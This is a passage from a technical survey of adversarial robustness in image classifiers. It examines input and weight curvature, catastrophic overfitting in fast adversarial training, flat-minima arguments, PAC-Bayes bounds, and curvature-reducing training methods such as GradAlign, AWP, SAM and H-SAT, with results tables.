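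where K_R is the largest Hessian norm within distance R of the image. For a gap of 2, a slope of 1 and K_R = 1, the guarantee is 1.24, and without curvature it would be 2. The guarantee covers the network itself and not just an approximation, but K_R is hard to compute. Their training method penalises the Hessian norm at the clean image only, which it finds with ten steps of gradient ascent for every wrong class.

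Mustafa and colleagues tested the method only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). They chose settings that kept clean accuracy at or above 99% on MNIST and 88% on Fashion-MNIST, and attacked with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts. The penalty did better than a penalty on the gradient alone. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training was still more robust than the method up to a budget of 4.0.

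They also found that multiplying the Hessian by the gradient, as CURE does, clearly underestimates the Hessian's norm, but they tested this on the Hessian of a score gap rather than of the loss. For the loss, the gradient Jᵀ(p − y) and the curvature JᵀSJ share the factor J, and with two classes the gradient lies exactly along the top eigenvector. The underestimation may therefore matter less for CURE than their result suggests.

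### Catastrophic overfitting as a loss of linearity

One-step adversarial training also depends on local linearity, since FGSM is the best L∞ attack on a linear loss. Qin and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps. With one or two steps, γ was around 10 and robust accuracy was 0.0%. With four or more, γ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed this failure as it happened. They measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and at a random point within the budget. A value of 1 means that the gradient points the same way everywhere. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255, and around epoch 23 it changed abruptly:

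| Measure on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Until then, the average PGD loss had never been more than 5% above the FGSM loss. Afterwards, FGSM no longer found harmful changes, so training on its examples no longer made the network resistant to such changes.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed how alignment can collapse in a much smaller network, which had a single convolutional layer with four filters and was trained at 10/255. One filter became an edge detector that amplifies fine noise, and its weights kept growing. Its ReLU outputs were mostly zero on a clean image, but slight noise made nearly half of them positive, so the gradient changed completely. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find such filters in deep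 networks, so the mechanism there may be more complex.

In this case the damage comes from kinks, which the exact Hessian does not capture. In a two-class model without kinks, the gradient always points along w, so alignment is 1 no matter how large the curvature is.

Starting FGSM from a random point, with a step of 1.25ε, raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy again collapsed to 0%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the random start helps because it shortens the average perturbation to about 7/255 per pixel, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. When they stopped both methods early, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start. Wong and colleagues, who proposed the random start, thought it helped by making the adversarial examples more varied.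 Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD example to a corner of the allowed box, which did not lower robust accuracy (50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training).

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds this penalty to the FGSM training loss:

1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))

where η is a random point within the budget. The penalty affects only the direction of the gradient and not its size. It prevented catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 at budgets up to 32/255 and in runs of up to 200 epochs. It did not stop robust overfitting, which seems to be a separate problem. On ImageNet, FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255 even without GradAlign.

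GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower because it differentiates through input gradients. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) instead penalises the error of the linear approximation at the FGSM example, and combines this with a scaled step size.

### Newer accounts of the collapse

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* describes a possible early warning of catastrophic overfitting. Some FGSM examples have a lower loss than the clean image, although the attack was meant to raise it. A few of these abnormal examples appear before catastrophic overfitting, when the network is only slightly distorted. Penalizing them prevented catastrophic overfitting with almost no extra computation. Counting them during training also takes little computation, since it needs only the clean and attacked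 losses.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the collapse as trigger overfitting, similar to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a planted pattern. On this view, the network gets the right answer from the perturbation itself. The FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues fits this account, since it was more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse, as its title states, to a drift in the weights. The growing filter in the four-filter network would be an example.

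These accounts are compatible with a loss of linearity, because they concern what the network learns and how its weights change during training, while gradient alignment measures the effect on the attack. *SORA* groups many of the remedies by strategy, such as adding more noise or adapting the step size to each image.

### The quadratic upper bound loss

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, use curvature with respect to the scores, which is the matrix S. Its largest eigenvalue is at most ½. If an attack changes the scores by Δz, the attacked loss is therefore at most

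ℓ(x) + Δzᵀ(p − y) + ¼‖Δz‖²

They train on this bound instead of the attacked loss. Suppose an attack on a two-class model lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.6 by moving both scores equally far in opposite directions. The attacked loss is 0.51 and the bound is 0.69. The difference acts as a penalty on large changes in the scores, and the program doesn't have to compute second derivatives. The bound covers only the perturbation the attack found, so a worse one may exist.

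You and Lee tested it with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, keeping the weights from the most robust epoch. The table shows clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack, and training time for some of the methods. N-FGSM is a one-step method with stronger noise.

| Method | Usual loss | Upper bound loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 84.32%, 43.34%, 0.86 h | 71.13%, 38.48%, 1.16 h |
| N-FGSM | 81.21%, 45.17%, 0.58 h | 80.76%, 47.00%, 0.70 h |
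| FGSM with GradAlign | 82.93%, 45.75%, 3.02 h | 79.75%, 47.33%, 3.27 h |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.53%, 48.33%, 2.34 h | 80.24%, 49.91%, 2.64 h |

Most methods gained one to two points of robust accuracy and lost some clean accuracy. The random-start method lost both robust and clean accuracy, which You and Lee attribute to its poor adversarial examples. GradAlign took longer than ten-step PGD training and was less robust. N-FGSM with the bound came within 1.4 points of PGD training in less than a third of the time.

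On 1,000 test images, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the input was generally smaller with the bound. This agrees with the results for CURE and LLR, but the bound also directly limits changes in the scores, so the lower curvature may not explain why the networks were more robust.

### When low curvature is misleading

A small input Hessian can mean that J is small, which makes the scores hard to change. It can also mean that S is small because the network is very certain, or that the nearest kinks lie close to the measured point but not at it. In the last two cases the network may be easy to fool, and gradient masking can produce both. Defensive distillation shrinks S, and one-step training can create kinks. Certainty may also help explain why input curvature did not track robustness in Yao and colleagues' experiments.

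Several checks separate the cases:

- Measure the input gradient of the score gap m as well as that of the loss. The ratio m/‖∇m‖ estimates the distance to the boundary and stays the same if all scores grow by the same factor. In the table of two-class models, it is 1.10 for both the original model and the one with inflated scores.
- Repeat the finite-difference measurement with several steps h, up to the size of the budget. If curvature is low for a tiny h and high for a larger one, there are kinks in between.
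- Compute γ or the gradient alignment over the whole budget. The search for γ should start from random points and should also try a loss based on score gaps, because it can get stuck for the same reasons as an attack.
- Compare weak and strong attacks. Low curvature throughout the region implies that FGSM does nearly as well as PGD, so a large gap contradicts a low reading. A small gap is not proof of robustness, because masking can defeat both attacks.
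- Run the tests for gradient masking described earlier, especially an attack that needs no gradient.

Even adversarially trained networks can show some gradient masking. When Qin and colleagues switched from a weaker attack to their strongest one on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 5.6 points for a PGD-trained network and by 2.2 points for an LLR-trained one.

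## Deciding whether a flat minimum means a robust model

The idea that flat minima are robust can mean that flat models resist attack however they were trained, or that, among adversarially trained models, flatter ones lose less robustness between training and test images. The second, narrower claim has better evidence.

### Sharpness and attack accuracy across batch sizes

The best-known evidence for the broad claim comes from networks trained without adversarial examples. In 2018, Yao and colleagues trained one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at eight batch sizes, without weight decay or dropout, until the training loss was 0.001 or lower. They then attacked the test images with FGSM at an L∞ budget of 0.02.

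| Batch size | Clean accuracy | Sharpness, training images | Top input eigenvalue, test images | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 77.68% | 0.64 | 200.7 | 30.38% |
| 32 | 76.77% | 0.97 | 234.5 | 31.23% |
| 64 | 77.32% | 0.77 | 195.0 | 32.59% |
| 128 | 78.84% | 1.33 | 128.1 | 25.20% |
| 256 | 78.54% | 3.34 | 132.4 | 19.99% |
| 512 | 79.25% | 16.88 | 100.0 | 12.94% |
| 1,024 | 78.50% | 51.67 | 146.9 | 8.40% |
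| 2,048 | 77.31% | 80.18 | 240.2 | 3.77% |

The eight networks form 28 pairs, and in 26 of them the sharper network is less accurate under attack. Input curvature barely predicts this accuracy, since the network with the lower input eigenvalue is more accurate under attack in only 13 of the 28 pairs. The 15 exceptions include the pair with batch sizes 32 and 512, compared in the first section. Clean accuracy hardly changes, although sharpness rises 125-fold.

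A deeper CIFAR-10 network showed the same pattern. As batch size increased from 256 to 2,048, its sharpness rose from 0.62 to 4.30 and its accuracy under the same attack fell from 38% to 16%. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack fell from 34.48% at a batch size of 64 to 28.37% at 256. The CIFAR-100 rows for batch sizes 256 and 512 are identical in almost every column, so one of them is probably a copying error.

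Sharpness may not be the cause, because batch size also affects the noise in each update and the number of updates, and either could change robustness in ways unrelated to sharpness. The networks could also differ in final loss, since the stopping rule allows a network to end well below 0.001. Such a network would be more certain about its training images, which by itself lowers measured sharpness.

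The attack is a bigger problem, because FGSM can make an ordinary network look far more robust than it is. It did so at a similar budget with the original ResNet-18 of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Yao and colleagues write that a ten-step version of FGSM made no difference in the batch-size experiments. But in their fine-tuning experiments, that version was much stronger than FGSM on another ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. All eight networks in the table may have a true robust accuracy near zero. If so, the last column would mostly rank them by how well a single gradient step works, which depends on how close to linear the loss is around each image.

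### Flatness among adversarially trained models

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, tested the narrower claim. They found no correlation between the top Hessian eigenvalue and robustness in their models. Rescaling the weights of one network moved that eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936 without affecting its robustness. They therefore measured how much the adversarial loss L_ε rises when the weights θ move by ν:

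average-case: average over random ν of L_ε(θ + ν), minus L_ε(θ)

worst-case: maximum over ν of L_ε(θ + ν), minus L_ε(θ)

Lower values mean a flatter loss. In each layer, the length of the weight change ν is at most ξ times the length of that layer's weights, so rescaling the layers without changing the function does not affect either measure. The average-case measure uses ten random changes with a very large step, ξ = 0.5. The worst-case measure uses ξ = 0.00075, because the loss rises much faster in the worst direction. Both measures compute the adversarial examples on the changed weights, so they include the part of the curvature that a Hessian on fixed adversarial examples leaves out.

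The main models were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD at 8/255 for 150 epochs, without early stopping. Stutz and colleagues varied the loss function, optimiser, activation function, data and regularisation strength, and added pretrained models from RobustBench. The table shows some of the results, with error rates converted to accuracies.

| Training | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Average-case | Worst-case |
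|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 56.8% | 51.1% | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| AutoAugment (stronger image distortions) | 52.1% | 46.0% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| TRADES | 84.2% | 43.3% | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Entropy-SGD (an optimiser that seeks flat regions) | 53.9% | 41.4% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| MART | 79.2% | 39.0% | 0.73 | 3.17 |
| Label smoothing | 92.0% | 38.8% | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| PGD training | 89.3% | 37.2% | 1.21 | 6.48 |

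Across all the models, the average-case measure had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 and a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.87 with the adversarial loss on test images. The worst-case measure had a Pearson correlation of 0.54. Within a single run, both measures and the test loss worsened once robust overfitting began.

These correlations are with the test loss, while the narrower claim is about the gap between training and test. The paper only plots that gap, but it lists the robust accuracies of 19 models. Across these models, the average-case values have a rank correlation of about 0.87 with the gap in robust accuracy, so the claim holds for this set.

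In the same list, flatness predicts little about a method's best robustness. Keeping each model's most robust epoch raises the baseline from 37.2% to 45.4% and shrinks most of the differences between methods. The rank correlation between final flatness and robust error at the best epoch is about −0.08. The flatness values belong to the final weights, so there could still be a relationship among early-stopped models, but the weak correlation suggests that flatness mainly reflected how badly each model had overfitted.

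The model's confidence may account for part of the correlation between flatness and robustness. Suppose a two-class model scores the correct class 2 higher than the other on an attacked image, and that one change to the weights raises this gap to 5 while another lowers it to −1. The loss rises by 0.53, from 0.13 to an average of 0.66. Doubling every parameter in the final layer makes the gaps 4, 10 and −2, and the loss then rises by 1.05. On an image that the model already misclassifies under attack, with a gap of −2, the doubling raises the loss from 2.13 to 4.02. The model now looks sharper and has a higher adversarial loss on its mistakes, but it labels every image as before.

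Label smoothing, which trains a model to be less certain, fits this explanation. It nearly halved the average-case value compared with plain PGD training, but robust accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. Stutz and colleagues observe that reducing the adversarial loss barely improves accuracy while the loss stays above about 2.3, the loss of a model that gives ten classes equal probability.

### The PAC-Bayes argument

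PAC-Bayes theory offers a reason why flatness might limit the loss of robustness on new images. It bounds the average loss of a whole distribution of models. Choose a prior distribution P over the weights before seeing the data, and a posterior Q centred on the trained weights θ. Let L_D be the adversarial loss over all possible images and L_S the adversarial loss on N training images. If the loss never exceeds C, then for any fixed λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − α,

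average over Q of L_D ≤ average over Q of L_S + KL(Q‖P)/λ + λC²/(8N) + ln(1/α)/λ

The Kullback–Leibler term charges the model for moving away from the prior. Adding L_D(θ) − L_S(θ) to both sides and rearranging gives a bound for the trained network itself:

L_D(θ) − L_S(θ) ≤ [L_D(θ) − average of L_D] + [average of L_S − L_S(θ)] + KL(Q‖P)/λ + constant

The left side is the robust generalisation gap. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022) had already used a similar argument to include the Hessian trace in a bound for adversarial training. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, combine the trace with the size of the weights. Their printed bound repeats the loss over all images on the left side, but the second term should be the training loss.

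They drop the first bracket on the right, which is negative if the loss on new images curves upwards around θ on average. The other two terms simplify if both distributions are Gaussian with variance σₖ² for the weights Wₖ of layer k, and the prior is centred at zero. The Kullback–Leibler term is then the sum over layers of ‖Wₖ‖²/(2λσₖ²), where ‖Wₖ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The second bracket is the average rise in training loss when noise is added to the weights. To second order, it is ½σₖ² Tr(Hₖ) per layer, where Hₖ is the Hessian for that layer's weights. Xu and Zhang use the looser limit σₖ² Tr(Hₖ).

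A wide posterior makes the first of these costs small and the second large. Since the variance is free, one can choose the value that minimises

‖Wₖ‖²/(2λσₖ²) + σₖ² Tr(Hₖ)

The minimum is at σₖ² = ‖Wₖ‖/√(2λ Tr(Hₖ)), where the two costs are equal and add up to √(2/λ) · √(‖Wₖ‖² Tr(Hₖ)). For a layer with ‖Wₖ‖² = 100, a trace of 400 and λ = 50,000, each cost is 0.63. Cutting the trace to 100 would halve both. Leaving out the factor √(2/λ) and summing over the layers gives the Weight-Curvature Index:

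WCI = Σₖ √(‖Wₖ‖² Tr(Hₖ))

Multiplying a layer's weights by ten divides its trace by 100 if the next layer compensates, so the index does not change.

Several steps are weaker than the formula suggests. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so C exists only if the loss is clipped. The prior must not depend on the training data, but the best variance does. Xu and Zhang handle this by choosing from a finite set of variances. Computing Hₖ on fixed adversarial examples omits the extra curvature from the attacker's response, so the supposed upper bound may be too low. Negative eigenvalues can also make the trace misleadingly small, and if the trace is negative, the square root does not exist.

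Xu and Zhang computed the index during 200 epochs of adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The index followed the robust generalisation gap, especially during robust overfitting. They call the correlation strong, but in the main text they support this with learning curves and give no coefficient. Two curves from one run can move together because both respond to a cut in the learning rate. The cut starts robust overfitting and also raises the stability limit, which allows sharpness to rise.

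They also adjusted the learning rate whenever the index exceeded a threshold. Final robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.98%, compared with 46.35% for the usual schedule, while accuracy at the best epoch improved only from 53.04% to 53.80%. Thresholds from 10 to 100 gave similar results. Perhaps most of the improvement came from changing the learning rate, and the index itself mattered little. A run with the same sequence of learning rates, set in advance, would test this.

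### Flat regions that contain adversarial examples

The link from weights to inputs is easiest to see in a linear layer, where changing the input has the same effect as some change in the weights. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, extended this to deep networks. The final version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They split a network into a part that computes a list of features φ from the image and a weight matrix w that turns the features into class scores. For cross-entropy, the sharpness of w relative to its size has an exact formula for each image:

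κ = ‖w‖² Tr(H) = ‖w‖² ‖φ‖² Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the probability of class j. If the Hessian is measured on the same image, κ is the square of the final layer's term in the Weight-Curvature Index.

Suppose the features change by at most L times the change in the image, and ‖φ‖ is at least r. An attack of L2 length δ then changes the features by at most Lδ. The layer's response would be the same if the features had stayed fixed and w had changed by at most Lδ/r of its own length. Expanding the loss in w gives, at a minimum and for images scaled to length 1 or less,

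rise in loss ≤ δ²L²κ/(2r²) + δ³kmL⁶/(24r³)

with k classes and m features. Reducing κ shrinks only the first term. Even at κ = 0, the largest attack for which the bound keeps the rise below t has length (r/L²)(24t/km)^(1/3). With ten classes, 512 features, r = 1 and t = ln 10, this is 0.22 for L = 1 and 0.0022 for L = 10. The flatness of w therefore cannot make up for features that react strongly to small changes in the image.

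The bound also requires the gradient with respect to w to be zero for the image in question. The gradient approaches zero only as the model becomes certain. For a two-class model with p = 0.9, ‖w‖‖φ‖ = 10, and an attack equivalent to changing w by 5%, the omitted gradient term can be as large as 0.071, about three times the curvature term of 0.023. Low curvature alone therefore guarantees little robustness when the model's predictions are uncertain.

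Walter and colleagues tested the theory on ordinarily trained networks, mainly a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They multiplied w by factors from 0.25 to 50 and followed the loss along weak L2 attacks. Large factors made the loss almost constant around each image, up to a point where it rose sharply. Sharpness at the clean image predicted how far away that point was. But scaling doesn't change the predicted labels, as in the earlier two-class model with inflated scores, so the same attacks succeed at the same distances. This refutes the broad claim for any sharpness measure that scaling can lower by making the network more certain.

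Walter and colleagues also recorded κ during a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255. It peaked early, near the decision boundary, and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. The adversarial examples ended in flat regions where the network gave the wrong class a probability close to 1. The researchers call such a region an "uncanny valley", a term from the title of their earlier paper, *The Uncanny Valley* (2024). The pattern follows from the formula, which contains the predicted probabilities but not the correct label. In a two-class model, Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is 0.5 at the boundary and 0.02 when the correct class has probability either 0.99 or 0.01.

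Looking at earlier layers does not avoid the problem. In a ReLU network, the Hessian for each layer's weights contains the same matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores, so high certainty flattens the loss with respect to every layer's weights. Walter and colleagues conclude that a useful measure would have to separate the stability of the features from the confidence of the classifier.

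Their results are consistent with those of Stutz and colleagues. The uncanny valley describes the curvature at single images in networks without adversarial training, while Stutz and colleagues compared the adversarial loss of robust networks over large changes in the weights. A correlation can hold among similarly trained models even though rescaling the scores would remove it.

### Flatness and ordinary generalisation

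The usual argument for the narrower claim is that the loss surface shifts a little between training and test data, and a flat minimum makes the shift harmless. This argument should also apply to ordinary models, and Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested it on them, without adversarial attacks, in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They measured adaptive sharpness, which is the rise in loss when each weight changes in proportion to its own size. They also measured it after dividing the model's output scores by their standard deviation, which removes the effect of multiplying all the scores by a constant.

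They measured the Kendall rank correlation between sharpness and test error, which is 1 if the sharper model has the higher error in every pair and −1 if it never does. For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was near zero or negative. For 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds, it never exceeded 0.04, although errors on one test of unusual sentences ranged from 45% to 95%. Among the base version of the image model CLIP and 71 fine-tuned versions, the flatter models did consistently worse on images unlike the training data.

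A controlled experiment on CIFAR-10 helps explain why older studies looked more favourable to flatness. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers, and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter models had lower test errors. But across all the ResNets, sharpness correlated only weakly with test error, at 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another. Sharpness tracked the learning rate more reliably than it tracked test error. Like the learning rate, batch size controls the noise in training, so the pattern in the batch-size table may be neat because only one setting varied.

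They also show that no single measure of sharpness suits all data. In a simple linear model whose coefficients are products of two weights, suitably scaled average-case sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute coefficient. Both measures equal 1 for the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0), but for (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) the average-case measure is 2 and the worst-case measure is 0.5. The measures therefore rank the two models in opposite order, and which ranking predicts test error depends on whether the true relationship involves few inputs or many. The two measures of Stutz and colleagues may differ in usefulness for a similar reason.

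The 2023 study refutes the general rule that flatter minima generalise better, so the shifting-surface argument is not enough on its own. The study leaves open whether the rule holds for adversarial training, where the gap between training and test performance is much larger. Stutz and colleagues' main evidence comes from ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, the setting in which flatness predicted ordinary test error best, so their correlation may not carry over to transformers or ImageNet.

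Low sharpness is no reason to expect a single finished model to be robust, and only strong attacks can test its robustness. During adversarial training, rising average-case sharpness is a plausible warning of robust overfitting. But measuring it requires attacking each of ten perturbed copies of the network. Robust accuracy on held-out images measures the overfitting directly and requires only one attack, on the network itself.

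## Lowering curvature during training

Several training methods are designed to flatten the adversarial loss with respect to the weights. Among adversarially trained models, flatness seems mostly to reflect how much a model has overfitted. If so, these methods should help most where plain adversarial training overfits or fails outright, and less where the baseline already uses early stopping.

### Raising the budget gradually

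Large budgets slowed early training and led to sharper minima in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, so they proposed to start with a small budget and increase it. In epoch d of a warm-up that lasts D epochs, their linear schedule sets the budget to

ε(d) = min( ε_max · d/D, ε_target )

The cosine schedule replaces d/D with ½(1 − cos(πd/D)), which rises more slowly at first. On CIFAR-10 the target was 8/255 and ε_max was 16/255, so both schedules reached the target halfway through the warm-up. The attack takes as many steps as before, so training takes no longer.

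A second version, periodic adversarial scheduling, restarts the budget and the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150 of a 200-epoch run. It saves the model at the end of each period and combines the predictions of the three saved models. Training again takes no longer, but each prediction requires running all three.

The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, converted from error rates to accuracies. The last column is the lowest accuracy under any one of five attacks.

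| Network and budget schedule | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, constant | 71.75% | 43.78% | 41.35% |
| VGG, linear warm-up | 76.44% | 43.91% | 41.61% |
| VGG, constant, three models | 71.67% | 45.76% | 43.44% |
| VGG, linear warm-up, three models | 78.12% | 46.97% | 44.37% |
| ResNet-18, constant | 81.38% | 45.00% | 42.74% |
| ResNet-18, linear warm-up | 81.45% | 46.54% | 44.31% |
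| ResNet-18, constant, three models | 79.00% | 51.02% | 49.02% |
| ResNet-18, linear warm-up, three models | 79.74% | 51.40% | 49.32% |

For a single VGG, warm-up cut clean error from 28.25% to 23.56% but barely changed PGD error, which went from 56.22% to 56.09%. For a single ResNet-18, warm-up improved accuracy under attack by about 1.5 points and had almost no benefit on clean images.

Most of the robustness gain in the periodic ResNet-18 results came from restarting the learning rate and combining three models. Together, these raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 6.3 points at a constant adversarial budget. Warming up the budget added only 0.3 points more.

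The single-model rows also describe networks after 200 epochs, without early stopping. Rice and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached about 53% against a ten-step PGD attack at its best epoch, so the 45.00% here probably reflects considerable robust overfitting. Warm-up shortens training at the full perturbation budget and may help simply by leaving less time to overfit. Liu and colleagues report no Hessian for the networks they trained with warm-up, so it is only a guess that warm-up leads to a flatter minimum.

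Warm-up has a clearer benefit where training at a constant budget fails. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, the narrowest LeNets did not converge at a constant budget but trained well with warm-up. Some runs failed to converge when the learning rate was warmed up instead.

### A curriculum based on the Hessian

A schedule can also adjust the attack image by image. Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2021), in *SAT*, add a limit on difficulty to the attacker's problem:

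max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y), subject to ψ(x + δ) ≤ λ

Here ψ measures how difficult an example is, and λ rises during training until the limit no longer matters. In H-SAT, the Hessian-based method, ψ is the largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian for that example. A fixed threshold proved hard to tune, so at each PGD step H-SAT ranks the images in a batch by estimated eigenvalue and lets the attack change only the fraction λ with the smallest estimates. One schedule starts at λ = 0.8 and reaches 1 by epoch 30.

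Sitawarin and colleagues' estimate of the eigenvalue has a flaw, at least as printed. A step of length α along the normalised weight gradient changes the loss by α times the gradient's length, plus ½α² times the curvature in that direction. Isolating the curvature requires subtracting the first term and dividing by ½α². The printed upper bound instead adds another copy of the first term and divides by α, so for small α the loss and its slope outweigh the curvature. The paper reports rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.65 between the practical estimate and the exact eigenvalue. H-SAT may therefore rank images largely by how hard they are for the network. Even the exact eigenvalue is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because it is also small for images that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

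A second method, P-SAT, stops the attack on an image once the probability of some wrong class exceeds that of the correct class by λ. It does not use the Hessian. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and all models were trained with early stopping on validation images.

| Data, network and budget | PGD training | H-SAT | P-SAT |
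|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20, 8/255 | 80.67%, 45.19% | 81.85%, 44.88% | 83.99%, 44.54% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet, 8/255 | 86.18%, 49.72% | 85.56%, 47.25% | 86.84%, 50.75% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20, 8/255 | 51.76%, 21.93% | 56.64%, 22.25% | 57.90%, 22.93% |
| Imagenette, ResNet-34, 16/255 | 49.10%, 28.00% | 69.10%, 35.45% | 72.20%, 31.25% |

On CIFAR-10, H-SAT made both networks slightly less robust. Its large gains came on Imagenette, at twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget. On MNIST at a budget of 0.45, plain PGD training stalled and the network gave every image the same label, while H-SAT reached 98.35% accuracy on clean images and 54.10% under attack. As with budget warm-up, the curriculum helps most when the full attack is too hard for a network that has only started to learn.

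H-SAT takes about 50% more training time than PGD training, while P-SAT takes slightly less, because it cuts some attacks short.

Sitawarin and colleagues also tracked the top eigenvalue and trace on adversarial examples during CIFAR-10 training. After the first cut in the learning rate, both values were lowest for P-SAT, then H-SAT, and highest for plain PGD training. P-SAT never estimates an eigenvalue, which suggests that the easier early attacks did most of the flattening. The gap between robust training and robust test accuracy was 2.42 points for PGD training, 2.08 for H-SAT and 2.33 for P-SAT, with overlapping confidence intervals. H-SAT had the smallest gap even though P-SAT had the lowest curvature, but Sitawarin and colleagues call the order of the gaps consistent with the curvature.

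### Perturbing the weights

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) applies the attacker's idea to the weights. Wu, Xia and Wang introduced it in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020). It minimises the adversarial loss at the worst weights near the current ones:

min over θ of max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of (1/N) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ + v; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

Each image has its own change δᵢ, but all images share the weight change v. One training step runs as follows:

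1. Attack the images at the current weights θ, as usual.
2. Hold the adversarial examples fixed and take a gradient step in the weights that raises their loss. This step is v.
3. Compute the weight gradient at θ + v.
4. Return to θ and apply that gradient there.

The limit on v works better if it is relative to the size of the weights. In the earlier two-weight model with loss ½(ab − 1)², a v of length 0.1 can raise the loss to about 0.011 at (1, 1) and 0.5 at (10, 0.1). AWP would push training strongly toward (1, 1), although both solutions compute the same function. Limiting each weight's change to 10% of its own size removes this bias.

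AWP penalises the slope of the loss as well as its curvature, because adversarial training usually ends with a nonzero gradient.

*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) tested how the size of the weight change affects robustness. Small changes somewhat improved robustness at the best epoch, and large ones significantly reduced it. The paper argues that this is because the network has to use some of its capacity to withstand the weight changes. It attributes most of AWP's gain to suppressing robust overfitting, which early stopping also addresses.

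Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses the same kind of weight step on clean images. It minimises the largest clean loss L₀(θ + v) within the radius ρ. SAM needs two forward-backward passes per update, one more than ordinary training. With adversarial examples in place of clean ones, SAM's objective becomes that of AWP, apart from how each method measures v. The extra pass is then a smaller relative increase, since training with a ten-step attack already takes 11 passes per update.

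When used only on clean images, SAM is best seen as a regulariser for ordinary accuracy. It does not search for harmful changes to the input, and a loss that is flat in the weights does not by itself make a network robust.

### Penalising the trace

A direct penalty adds a measure of curvature to the loss. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, by Zifan Wang, Nan Ding and colleagues, uses the Hessian trace. Hutchinson's estimator proved too noisy to use at every update, so they penalise only the trace for the last layer, which has an exact formula. For PGD training, the objective is

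L_ε(θ) + γ‖θ‖² + (τ/N) Σᵢ ‖fᵢ‖² Σⱼ pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ)

where fᵢ is the list of features that the last layer receives for adversarial example i, and pᵢⱼ is the predicted probability of class j. The network computes both anyway, so the penalty needs no second derivatives of its own. With TRADES, the penalty has one term for the clean image and another for the attacked one.

For example, suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, its features have a squared length of 1,000, and τ is 0.0005, the best value in the ImageNet experiments. The trace is 1,000 × 0.18 = 180, and the penalty is 0.0005 × 180 = 0.09, nearly as large as the cross-entropy loss of 0.105. Smaller features or more certain predictions would lower the penalty.

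Halving the features and doubling the last layer's weights divides the trace by four without changing the network's outputs. The weight penalty γ‖θ‖² discourages this rescaling but does not rule it out.

The last layer is a small part of the network, so a penalty on that layer alone might leave most of the curvature in place. Zifan Wang and colleagues prove that, in a feed-forward ReLU network, a quantity related to each layer's curvature is at most the corresponding quantity for the next layer times a factor that depends on the weights and can be large. They also trained a three-layer network on 500 points in the plane, where computing the full trace is easy. After about 60 epochs, the last-layer penalty lowered the full trace nearly as much as a penalty on every layer did. Their main experiments used vision transformers, which the theorem does not cover.

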